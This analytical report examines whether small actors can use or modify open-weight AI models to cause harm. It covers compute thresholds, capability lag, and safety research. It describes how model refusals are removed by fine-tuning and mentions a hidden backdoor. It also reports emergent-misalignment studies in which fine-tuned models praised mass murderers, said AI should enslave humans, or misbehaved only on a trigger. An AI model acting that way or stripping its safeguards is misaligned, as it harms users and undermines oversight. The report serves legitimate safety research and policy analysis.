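The measured lag also depends on the choice of test questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that models from different years should not be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Once open and closed models both score close to 100% on an old test, it can no longer show a lag. The ranking company Artificial Analysis recently revised its main index and added, among other things, a test of how often models make things up. On the revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On the index that Raschka used, also from Artificial Analysis, the two models score 337 and 368, a proportionally much smaller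 gap.

Test scores may understate what open-weight models can do. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. AISI also did not tune the models for its tests, whereas a determined attacker probably would tune them.

Most of this evidence fits a lag of roughly four to seven months between open and closed models in cyber ability. How much that lag matters in practice depends on how fast closed models improve. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-source models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. On those figures, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The lag could stay the same for years while the abilities that anyone can download kept growing.

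None of these measurements covers biology, where the case for catastrophic misuse is clearest. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. The lag in biology could be longer if closed developers' filters and a shortage of suitable training data hold open-weight models back, or shorter if most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers.

### Models that run on one graphics card

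The strongest open-weight models are free to download but too large for a home computer. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even in a compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 18 of them just to hold the model. A small company could rent that many, and so could a criminal who needed them for a few hours and had a few hundred dollars. But the rental company would have the customer's payment details and could in principle notice what the machines were doing.

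Someone who wants to avoid this needs a model that fits on hardware they own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a single top-end gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model with about 30 billion parameters that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of December 2024, had scored 52. One such gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 at the time of Epoch AI's analysis.

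Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Small models can also store fewer facts. A small model may reason well about a question that contains all the necessary information but fail at a task that requires obscure knowledge, and a dangerous project may well require such knowledge.

The finding is also old by the standards of this field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, has no later measurement for consumer hardware. More recent scores suggest that small models have fallen further behind. According to Tom's Hardware, two current models of roughly this class, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, both score 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, less than a third of the leading closed model's 65. In August 2025,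 Alibaba's small model scored more than three quarters as high as the leader, GPT-5. Artificial Analysis has changed the index since then, and twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability, so the two comparisons only hint at a wider gap.

Small models keep improving in absolute terms, though, as Puri's measurements also suggest. A criminal will therefore be able to do more in private over time, probably a year or more behind the closed frontier. The cyber results for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 don't apply here, because all three need server hardware.

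### Training from scratch at falling cost

A small actor that did not want to depend on models released by others would have to train its own. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year because of algorithmic progress, which includes better model designs, better training methods and, in some definitions, better data.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* relies on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that progress in language models doubles the effect of a given amount of compute about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Other estimates put the yearly factor around 6, and the highest put it around 60.

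The difference matters a great deal for how long a threshold remains useful. If the compute needed for a certain ability falls by the same factor every year, the waiting time is

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ log(yearly factor)

For an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold in California and New York, this gives the following times.

| Yearly factor | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 10²³ FLOP |
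|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A startup could afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, it takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on a thousand chips. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.1 million, plus the cost of failed runs, data and staff. A run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $110,000, which a criminal group or a wealthy individual could pay. So people of modest means would have to wait about six years at the slowest rate, and less than two at the fastest, to train a model from scratch with the abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP today.

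One reason for the disagreement is that real models rarely allow a clean comparison. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 have almost the same score (142.0 and 142.2), but their estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. Taken literally, this means the compute required for this level of ability fell eightfold in three months, or several thousandfold per year, which is not a credible rate of progress. The two companies probably had different methods and priorities at the same time, and the compute estimates may be wrong.

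Another reason is that later developers can learn from earlier ones. They know which methods work, and they may use distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and leaves the stronger model's compute out of the total. Estimates that include these advantages are higher than estimates of how quickly the leading developers improve their own methods. The higher estimates may be more relevant to a small actor, but they also depend on a frontier developer having recently done the expensive work. Some improvements may also work best at very large scale, in which case a startup would gain less from them than the average suggests.

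The same data show that the parent training run is less visible than it might seem, which weakens the best reason to doubt that monitoring misses much. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimates for the other open-weight flagships of that time, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴. All of these are below the European threshold of 10²⁵, although they would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in the MIRI proposal. GPT-4, which scores about 22 points lower than Kimi K2.5, took more than three times as much compute in 2023. The European threshold would not have identified the companies behind these open-weight models, though a regulator could find them without it because they are large and well known.

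Distributed training, which spreads a single run across many sites, could make large runs harder to spot without reducing the total computing they need.

### Diminishing returns and the "meek" models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* bases its argument from diminishing returns on two developers, one who always spends $1,000 on training and one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year) and cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year). Their models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, follows a standard formula.

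loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Here C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. Ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the rest of the error.

With these numbers, the big spender pulls ahead at first, and the difference in loss peaks at roughly 0.20 after about 3.3 years. It then shrinks because both developers are approaching the same floor. After ten years the difference is about 0.09, although the big spender is by then paying about 340,000 times as much for each model. After 15 years it is about 0.03.

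The difference hardly changes if spending at the top stops growing after five years. With an older formula, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three. The gap closes even sooner for people who only want to run models, because the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year.

How soon a small actor can get dangerous capability depends largely on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. *Meek Models* offers some evidence that it does, including a fit between loss and scores on a broad knowledge test. But the same analysis shows that an advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps. If one model gets 80% of steps right and another gets 60%, the first completes a five-step task 33% of the time and the second only 8%. This may be one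 reason GLM-5.2 was further behind on the 32-step network attack than on short tasks.

The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to run, the best have moved much closer to the overall leader. When the comparison instead uses model size as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seems to have stayed constant or even grown.

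The argument also assumes that AI models learn by predicting a fixed body of human text. This was already becoming less true when the paper came out in 2025. Developers now also train models by trial and error on programming and other tasks, and on data that models generate themselves. A model that learns this way can acquire skills that few people have written about, so there is no obvious common floor for the large and the small developer to approach. *Meek Models* acknowledges uncertainty about such cases. It also makes an exception for contests between opponents, where a slight advantage can decide the outcome and the side with more compute might keep pulling ahead. Cyberattack and defence is one such contest.

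The model also assumes that the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms at the same time as the large one. Closed developers keep many of their methods secret, so in practice a startup or criminal group would get some of them late or never, and would progress more slowly than in the model.

Still, the first premise requires only that a small actor reach a level of capability that is dangerous in itself, which is less than the paper claims. The actor doesn't have to come close to the frontier. At the paper's rates, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP after about ten years, even if the leading companies were far ahead by then. Whether stronger AI in other hands would make such a model harmless is a separate question.

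### A much cheaper kind of AI

All these estimates assume that current methods will stay in use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about "brain-like AGI", thinks a different kind of learning algorithm may replace those methods. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Byrnes expects that large language models will probably not become AGI, but that an algorithm closer to the one in the human brain eventually will. He thinks this algorithm might need surprisingly little computing power.

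A rough calculation shows why this would matter. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over 20 years of life. The figure of 10¹⁵ is a common guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The 20-year total is below every threshold for frontier models in current law, and even below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI proposal.

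Nobody has such an algorithm, and there are reasons to doubt that a small group would be the first to use one. The calculation leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain. Finding the algorithm might take thousands of failed experiments. The largest companies also employ many of the people most likely to find it, and if someone else published it, those companies could apply far more compute to it within weeks. The possibility is serious enough that nobody should treat the compute thresholds as a permanent defence, but it doesn't show when they would fail.

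### What could break the trend

The lag in released models depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their best models, and some have become more hesitant. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which showed that a company known for open-weight models can decide that one is too risky to publish immediately. Governments may also restrict releases. In August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios.

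Chinese developers may also find it harder to keep up. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because of the chip shortage. Anthropic says it has strengthened its defences against companies that train on Claude's outputs. Tom's Hardware suggests that such obstacles could increase the lag to as much as nine months.

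Other companies are moving in the opposite direction. Meta had kept its Muse Spark model closed since April 2026 but later published an open-weight version, which it called the most capable from the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Amazon's Ergo followed in December. These companies have commercial reasons to publish, since they want developers to build on their models. One strong release is enough to advance the frontier of open-weight models.

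If every leading developer stopped publishing model weights tomorrow, new abilities would reach small actors mainly through cheaper training, which could take from one year to more than six, or through theft. A halt would come late for cyberattacks, because copies of GLM-5.3 are already circulating. It could make more of a difference in biology if today's open-weight models can't yet give a novice much help.

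## What modification can add to a released model

GLM-5.3 was already dangerous when Z.ai published it. Premise 2 is that people who download a model can make it more dangerous than it was at release.

Modification can remove a model's refusals, add skill in a narrow field, draw out ability the model already had, or change its aims or character. A regulator mainly needs to know whether the original developer could have measured the result before publishing the weights.

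### Removing refusals

Someone with a model's weights can often undo its trained safeguards easily. This gives them access to what the model could already do but doesn't teach it anything new, so a developer can measure the effect in advance by testing a version of its own model that doesn't refuse requests.

Tests of the version intended for release can greatly understate what a modified version can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025, on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored about zero because it always refused to answer. A version they had trained to comply and to do well in biology scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

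This problem probably gets worse as models improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose developers would notice and block many direct attempts. Tests of the open-weight model alone would miss this risk.

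Removing refusals therefore makes a model more dangerous than it was at release, but not more dangerous than a careful developer could have known.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Added skill is harder to measure in advance, because the developer has to guess what training other people might do. OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most detailed published attempt to measure it, but that model is much weaker than the best ones people can download today.

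Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make its larger version as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a similar model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level there and they doubted that fine-tuning would bring it much closer.

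OpenAI labels a model "High" if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, such a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

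| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | one point better | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | worse | slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better than all three |

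In four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1-0528. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing and from better use of a web browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, although Wallace and colleagues had prepared training data for that skill.

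In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and the model scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had trained the model extensively in these general skills before the experiment, and the specialised training did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

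Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk discovery.

OpenAI reports that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

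### How much the gpt-oss result can support

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the study's methods before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High in biology and chemistry in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't tell how close the modified model came to them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though it said this had not changed its conclusions.

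METR also noted an important case that the study did not cover. A biology startup might retrain the model extensively for its own research and then publish the new weights, which others could build on. The startup wouldn't need bad intentions, and it might have laboratory data that OpenAI never had. This seems the most plausible way for a small actor to add skill that the original developer could not have measured.

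The study could have underestimated a determined attacker in other ways too. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised data and gave the model simple tools. They also thought that training it on large amounts of text, including the material OpenAI had filtered out, might add knowledge that their shorter training did not. However, they tested the rival open-weight models without modifying them in the same way, so the rivals' worst-case abilities were higher than the table shows, and gpt-oss probably added even less to what was already available.

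Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that in making that last comparison OpenAI judged its model against a moving target, without external oversight. METR's review partly answers the complaint about oversight, but METR had no say in the release. The moving target is a real problem for decisions based on the comparison, because every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people can already download, even as those small additions accumulate with each release. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and recommended also looking at a model's absolute level of danger.

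The cybersecurity result may also be outdated. Gpt-oss failed mainly because it lacked general skill at long tasks, and newer models are much better at them. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did far better than its predecessor after specialised training. Z.ai is a large developer and may have made other improvements at the same time, so this doesn't show what a criminal group could achieve. But it suggests that specialised training can add a lot when the underlying model is strong enough.

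### Tests of later open-weight models

A similar study followed in July 2026, when the American developer Thinking Machines published Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it trained versions of Inkling and a smaller sibling model to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions gave no more help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than other open-weight models already did. The company published no scores for these versions, and it describes removing refusals but not trying to add skill.

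Inkling was also not the strongest open-weight model of its time. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 64% on a test of doing computer tasks through text commands, compared with 83% for GLM-5.2 and 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study is therefore weak evidence about models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and neither Moonshot nor Z.ai seems to have published a comparable experiment on them. Yet Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, say that worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning are necessary before any open-weight release.

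Some developers have decided against such tests. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its 2025 safety report on Code World Model because it assumed that attackers would not be experts in developing language models. That assumption is weak because one expert can modify a model and share it with non-experts.

### The ceiling argument

The gpt-oss study is good evidence that a small actor can use whatever large developers release but can rarely push it past the frontier. OpenAI's researchers had large advantages over an ordinary attacker, and their modified model still did worse than o3 on most tests. Almost all of a model's ability comes from its original training, and fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. The developer has usually already applied the best methods it knows. If somebody outside discovers a better one, the leading companies can use it too, on stronger models.

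Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, who have the hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune them. They add that these actors can share an unsafe version with people who could not have made it themselves, though recipients would still need the hardware to run it.

The argument is weakest in narrow fields. Leading developers have no commercial reason to train their models on every obscure skill, and they may deliberately avoid training them in dangerous fields. A small team with unusual data could therefore produce the world's best model for one task. In cybersecurity, for example, the winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Nobody seems to have shown that a small actor has surpassed the leading models in a field where the result could be catastrophic, but the gpt-oss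 study covered only two fields and one model.

Even if modified open-weight models stay below the best closed models, that limit rises as closed models improve. OpenAI treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. Open-weight models have since overtaken o3 in general ability, so a modified one could remain well behind the best closed models and still exceed the level that reassured OpenAI about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High.

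### Ability that nobody could draw out at release

The ceiling argument also depends on the developer being able to find out what its model can do. A common reply is that later techniques can draw out abilities that were inaccessible at release.

The standard example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not yet public products. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, that September. A few months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little training it could take to get similar behaviour from an ordinary model. They fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult questions with long worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 8 to 17 out of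 30, higher than that of OpenAI's o1 preview. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

The reply is that someone could do the same with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could not have measured the result in July 2024, because neither the worked solutions nor the knowledge of how to use them was public. Some people who make this argument conclude that a regulator should judge a release by how much training went into the model, instead of by what testers can currently get it to do.

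Muennighoff and colleagues did not train the Llama model, so the example is partly an extrapolation. But Nous Research, an American startup, later turned Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model called Hermes 4, which it published in August 2025. According to the company's technical report, Hermes 4 solved about 82% of the problems from the same competition. DeepSeek had measured 23% for the original Llama model and 9% for GPT-4o, the leading closed model when Llama 3.1 came out.

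This is strong evidence that pre-release tests do not show the most a model will ever be able to do. A regulator who approved the Llama model in 2024 based on its mathematics scores would have been badly wrong about its ability a year later. The result is weaker evidence that such improvements need little training, because Nous Research used about five million examples, five thousand times as many as the *s1* dataset. With that much training, it is hard to tell skill the model already had from skill the training added.

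The ceiling argument also still holds in its relative form in the Llama case. By the time Hermes 4 came out, OpenAI's o3 had scored above 90% on the same competition. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, had reached about 80% in January 2025, so people who wanted that level of ability had no need to modify an old model. Latent ability would matter much more if companies stopped publishing new weights. People could still make the models already in circulation more capable as techniques spread.

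It is also unproven that the gains carry over to the most dangerous fields. The *s1* training raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 49% to 60%, while the preview of o1 scored 73%. A model can solve a mathematics problem by thinking for longer, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. Wallace and colleagues similarly wrote that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge of the world than on reasoning. When they had the modified gpt-oss answer each biology question many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

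### Accidental misalignment

Modification can also change how a model behaves without making it more capable. ProjectDiscovery did this deliberately when it hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model, but developers can also cause a broad change in behavior by accident.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this effect and named it in the title of their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. A model is misaligned when its behaviour or aims conflict with what its developers and users want. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some answers praised mass murderers, recommended harmful actions or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

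On eight questions the researchers selected, the modified GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters showed a weaker effect, with about 5% of its answers to the selected questions misaligned. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, included newer models and found rates of up to about 50%.

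The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. When the user in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers. Models trained on secure code gave none. The misaligned model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code, and to have applied it elsewhere.

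Other researchers have reproduced the result with different data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI traced the effect partly to internal patterns associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was usually enough to restore normal behaviour.

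A small company could therefore damage a model's character without noticing. This is less likely than the laboratory results may suggest, because nearly all the examples in these experiments were bad, while a company's data would usually be mixed. The original developer could not have measured the result, because it depends on data the developer never saw. The company could often catch the problem by asking its model a few dozen questions unrelated to the fine-tuning, but this would not always work. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when a certain signal appeared in the prompt, and tests without the signal found almost no misalignment.

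A model that gives such answers is still far from a system that pursues its own aims. A model that says it wants to rule the world in one conversation usually gives a normal answer in the next. The experiments mostly measured single replies and did not show a model that kept the same goal over days, made plans to achieve it or hid those plans from its operators. This kind of fine-tuning also doesn't make a model better at long tasks, so its operators could probably stop it as easily as before.

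Even inconsistent misbehaviour could do harm if a company let the model act for long periods without supervision. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing something destructive at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model would probably misbehave far less often in ordinary work than on questions designed to provoke bad answers, and a destructive step would be more likely to delete files than to cause a catastrophe.

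Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than releasing a closed model does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. Emergent misalignment might eventually provide some, but for now it supports premise 2 mainly because it can make products unreliable.

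### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give an attacker knowledge the model lacks, so some developers try to keep hazardous material out of its training text.

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. These models had much less knowledge of the subject but performed just as well on unrelated tasks. They also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) estimate that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, although it also discarded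 many harmless documents.

A rough calculation puts this resistance in perspective.

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about seven hours of work for one H100 chip at half its peak speed, and would cost around $14 at $2 per hour. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could spend tens of thousands of times as much. Getting that much specialised text may be harder than getting the computing power, so the defence could still stop many people. But nobody has shown that it would withstand a well-funded team.

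Filtering the training data did little to reduce gpt-oss's ability in biology. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training text and roughly halved several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once they removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing material. The result could also mean that OpenAI filtered too little to make a difference.

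Casper and colleagues compared the available results and concluded that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well against general tendencies, such as rude or harmful answers, and against very specialised topics. It may not suit cybersecurity at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Thinking Machines thinks biology is more promising, since much of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular experimental findings that a model can't easily work out. The company acknowledges that a model with strong general reasoning might still reconstruct some of it.

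A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if someone supplies the relevant document, so the protection from filtering training data depends on how hard such documents are to find. Specialised biology models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, may be easier to retrain. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover harmful capabilities from these models even after developers have filtered the data.

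### Training for tamper resistance

Other researchers try to protect a finished model by training it so that later modification fails or takes a great deal of work. Ideally, removing the safeguards would take about as much work as training the model again. No published method comes close. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can often defeat current methods for making models refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. In many cases the knowledge was still in the model and had only become harder to reach. They also warn that poor tests have made some defences look more durable than they are.

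Casper and colleagues don't expect tamper resistance to be a complete solution. With enough data and training, people can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them more burdensome. That could still be worthwhile, because a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would stop most individuals, even if it didn't stop a wealthy criminal group. It would also give the group a reason to keep the modified model to itself.

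Under some newer proposals, a developer could train dangerous abilities into a separate module and leave it out of the published version, or encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware can run or modify them. Researchers have tested the modules only on small models, and nobody has demonstrated the encryption at the scale of a leading model.

All of these defences depend on many developers using them. A small actor can choose which model to download, so a carefully filtered model offers little protection while an unfiltered one of similar ability is available.

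## Which small actors matter and what they have done so far

Anyone can download thousands of modified models, so small actors do alter what large developers release. Premise 3 also requires that some of them make a model dangerous, either because they want to do harm or because they are careless.

### Four groups

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists three kinds of attacker who gain from open-weight models: people with little skill, criminal syndicates and groups working for a state. This section covers four groups. It drops the state groups, because states are not small actors, and adds two kinds of startup, because the list omits companies, which can do damage through carelessness.

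| Group | Usual motive | Skill | Computing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups that train and release their own models | Revenue and reputation | Very high | Thousands of chips | High |
| Startups that adapt other developers' models | A product for one market | Moderate to high | From one rented server to a few hundred chips | The company is public, its modifications often are not |
| Criminal groups | Mostly money | Mixed, and they can hire experts | Rented or stolen chips, perhaps a server of their own | Low until a crime comes to light |
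| Individuals | Anything from curiosity to mass murder | Mostly low, with a few experts | A home computer or a rented server | Very low |

A startup that trains its own models has investors, and it announces its releases because it wants customers. The main danger is that it publishes weights it hasn't tested well. Far more companies adapt existing models, and they have no reason to tell anyone how they did it. They rarely want to harm anybody, but they can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a biology company might make a model more capable in biology by training it on the company's own laboratory data.

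Criminal groups mostly want money and have little to gain from mass death, but they can still cause expensive damage. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American payments company, cost the company's owner about $3 billion. Terrorist organisations have similar computing power and visibility to criminal groups, but some of them want to kill large numbers of people.

Skill is becoming less useful for telling these groups apart. Anthropic analysed its database of malicious users and concluded that AI now links many parts of a cyberattack, so the old ways of separating high-risk from low-risk attackers work less well.

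### Several meanings of "small"

A company can be young or have little revenue, few staff or little computing power, and these don't always go together. Thinking Machines was about a year and a half old when it published Inkling, but it had raised roughly $2 billion. Moonshot, founded in 2023, trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both are young companies, but their computing power is much closer to that of the leading developers than to that of an ordinary small firm. A regulator would find them by looking at chips but might miss them by looking only at revenue.

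Z.ai is another awkward case because any regulator could identify it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the improvement over GLM-5.2 came solely from further training, so the clearest example of someone making an open-weight model more dangerous in this way comes from the model's original developer.

One person can also have a lot of computing power for a short time. Renting 1,000 H100 chips for a week would cost about $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At half their peak speed, the chips would perform

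1,000 × (4.9 × 10¹⁴) × 604,800 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is ten thousand times the compute used in the earlier fine-tuning example. It exceeds the fine-tuning limit in the MIRI proposal but is only about 3% of the European threshold for systemic risk. The cloud company would know that somebody had rented the chips, but it might not know why.

People who only want to run a strong model need much less. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that a group could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is too much for most individuals. But GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters and takes up 160 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, which some expensive desktop computers can hold in memory. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, puts the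 price of suitable consumer hardware at roughly $6,000 to $9,500. Someone with savings can therefore already run a capable hacking model at home, where no cloud company would see it.

### Documented misuse and who can observe it

Most documented misuse by small actors has involved unmodified closed models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." The same article reports that the Houthis in Yemen used Anthropic's Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all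 given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. No known case has reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

There is much less evidence about open-weight models, and apart from a cyberattack on Taiwan's government, it shows interest in using them for attacks more than actual attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in the Taiwan attack, which was automated. "Open-source" may describe the software that directs the agents and not the model they use, so it is uncertain whether the attack involved an open-weight model. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, an AI product designed for attacks and for running on private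 servers, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing.

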